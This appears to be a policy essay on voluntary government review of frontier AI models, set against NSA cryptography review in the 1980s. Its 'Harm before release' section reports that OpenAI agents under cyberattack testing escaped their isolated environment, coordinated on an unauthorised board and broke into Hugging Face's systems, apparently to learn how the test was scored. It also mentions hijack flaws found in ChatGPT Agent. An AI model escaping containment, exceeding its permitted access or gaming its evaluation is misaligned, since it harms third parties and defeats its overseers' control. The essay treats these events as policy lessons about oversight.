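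A former official criticizes the accord's weak wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He used to negotiate security agreements for the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, where the law required terms that officials could verify and enforce. The accord says the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. He would have written "will" or "shall", because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to believe something. The companies' only firm promise was to meet regularly to set standards.

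At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and officials added dates to the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then. These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired its auditor. As of November, the government had not said how it would monitor the companies.

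Most of the accord was still a plan when the companies met officials in early December. The companies had until the end of the month just to hire auditors, although Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) refers to evaluators "already embedded" under the accord. An auditor who visits occasionally would also see less than an evaluator who works at the company.

### Harm before release

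The NSA reviewed cryptography papers before publication because it worried that foreign governments would learn from them. Unpublished papers did not pose that risk, but an AI agent can cause harm before release, while its developer is still testing it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks in an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Between 11 and 13 July, many of them got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. Around 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

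Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the technical report it published the following month.

Review before release would have done little here, because the agents were not serving customers and OpenAI was not releasing anything. OpenAI's agreement with the government's testers was also already almost two years old. The testers might have learned from an earlier model that such agents were good at breaking into systems. But the danger also depended on how securely OpenAI ran its test, and examining a copy of the model would not have shown them that.

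### What should start a review

If release is too late, a review could begin at the start of training. The company knows the date and can estimate the computing power it will use, so compliance would be easy to check. Officials would get notice months in advance, as the NSA did when it read applications for research grants. But they would have no model to test. The company itself may not know what the model will be able to do, and much of a model's skill at working as an agent comes from later stages of training.

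Measured ability would be a better guide to danger. Under the June order, a model becomes "covered" when its measured skill at cyberattacks passes the NSA's threshold. But the benchmark is classified, so a company may not know that it should ask for a review. De Mooy suggests keeping the detailed tests secret but publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or ability, that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review.

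However, a model's score is known only after the test is run, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of this kind. A review triggered only by a high score would therefore have come too late in July. Officials would do better to use the scores of a company's previous model to decide how carefully the company should test its next one.

Reviewing a model before its first internal use would address the danger more directly. Review matters most when a company is about to give a new model tools and let it act for long periods, especially if it might reach the internet. A reviewer could ask how the company has isolated the agents, who is watching them and how staff would shut them down. These questions are about the company's precautions more than the model, and an outsider can answer many of them without knowing how the company trained the model.

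Voluntary review would be difficult because companies try out new versions constantly. If each of six companies tested one new version a week, reviewers would receive about 300 notices a year, at least three times the number of papers that cryptographers published in Wallerstein's time. A workable rule would have to require notice only for a new generation of models, a large rise in test scores or a new kind of access. Each of these criteria is open to interpretation, and only the company would know when it had met one.

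Incidents could also prompt a review. On 16 October CAISI's successor joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in publishing ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The practices ask companies to report cases in which agents took significant uninstructed actions that broke through the limits set for them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the request also covers near misses. Reports of near misses are especially useful because officials could learn of a weakness before it harms anyone outside the company. But companies can report only the incidents they notice, and OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

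The same guidance offers a practical starting point for review before internal use, because it advises companies to begin or resume training, testing or deployment only if their senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. A company that follows this advice already has to decide when a project is serious enough for its leaders to consider. With little extra work, it could send the government a short notice whenever they approve one. Officials would not need to review every notice, but they could ask for more detail about a few. The leaders' approval would be a better trigger for government review than release, although a company might avoid review by sending fewer decisions to its leaders.

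### Speed and expense

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June and the framework was ready two months later, far sooner than an ordinary federal rule. Townhall makes the same argument for the accord, which the companies signed 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared. An accord with few binding terms is quicker to write than a rule, but the testing agreements have also produced useful work.

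In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with another technique could have taken control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it is specific. Both sides gained from the test, since the government's staff learned how a new kind of product fails and the company received free expert advice.

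The National Research Council found in 1996 that informal understandings between governments can work very well, sometimes better than treaties, as long as relations stay good and both sides have common goals. They also leave room to treat each case differently. The same is probably true of understandings between an agency and a company. Because they depend on good relations, such arrangements can end suddenly. Anthropic's dispute with the military, for example, put in doubt its work with the government to test AI models for nuclear risks.

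The council also described a voluntary programme that failed partly because it was slow. In the 1980s the Defense Department created a centre to test the security of commercial computer systems. Companies would build secure systems, and the government would evaluate them free of charge and approve those that passed. But evaluations took far longer than companies could tolerate. Products were already going out of date when they were certified, and the certificate might not cover newer versions. By 1996 the programme had more or less fallen into disuse. The council's second explanation was that the military's idea of security did not suit most businesses.

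Another evaluation programme described in the same report did better. The NSA certified equipment that used the government's standard cipher, and for a time federal agencies bought only certified hardware. Many commercial customers also wanted the certificate because they had no other assurance that a product was secure, so companies had reasons beyond goodwill to submit their products.

The 30-day limit in President Trump's order should prevent delays like those in the computer security programme, but it may be too short to test an agent thoroughly. It is also unclear what companies would gain from review. The government could offer early warning of weaknesses, access to classified expertise, or a certificate that federal buyers require. Without such a benefit, a company that accepts review while it has a comfortable lead will be less willing to do so when a competitor is about to release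 a better model. Officials would most want to see its work at that point, because a company in a hurry is more likely to cut its own testing short.

### Whether cooperation needs a threat

The secrecy orders and export rules of the 1970s help explain why cryptographers agreed to negotiate with the NSA. They explain less well why researchers then submitted papers, because by 1981 the government had lifted the best-known orders and narrowed its reading of the rules. Prepublication review also seems to have faded while the government was still restricting exports of encryption software. The growth of the field and the spread of research abroad probably did more to end the review than any weakening of the legal threat. If so, voluntary review depended more on a small field and a competent reviewer than on compulsion.

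AI companies face a stronger threat. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models turned a voluntary framework into a licensing system, mainly because OpenAI limited its own launch so soon afterwards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different political position. The timing, and Altman's description of the limited launch as "bad news", suggest that OpenAI did not act voluntarily. But the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and the order of events does not prove that officials were punishing Anthropic for refusing a review.

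Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy", made case by case without clear rules. A threat this unpredictable is a poor basis for a system that depends on candor, because it may persuade companies to submit models but also gives them a reason to hide the worst results. If a company shows officials that its model can break into a power station's computers, it may get help with safeguards or may lose the right to sell the model for an unknown period. By contrast, an author who showed the NSA a dangerous paper in 1981 knew that the scheme itself could not stop her from publishing it.

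A threat would discourage candour less if it applied to companies that concealed a danger, and if companies that reported one knew in advance what officials could do and for how long. Officials would need Congress to make that promise reliable, because a later administration could otherwise withdraw it. The White House was considering whether to make the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

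Some companies want review to be mandatory. On the day The Decoder reported the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI has business motives as well as safety ones, since large firms can afford reviews more easily than small ones and a mandatory system might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. A company that already submits its models has a simpler reason to favour a law, which would make its competitors wait for review too.
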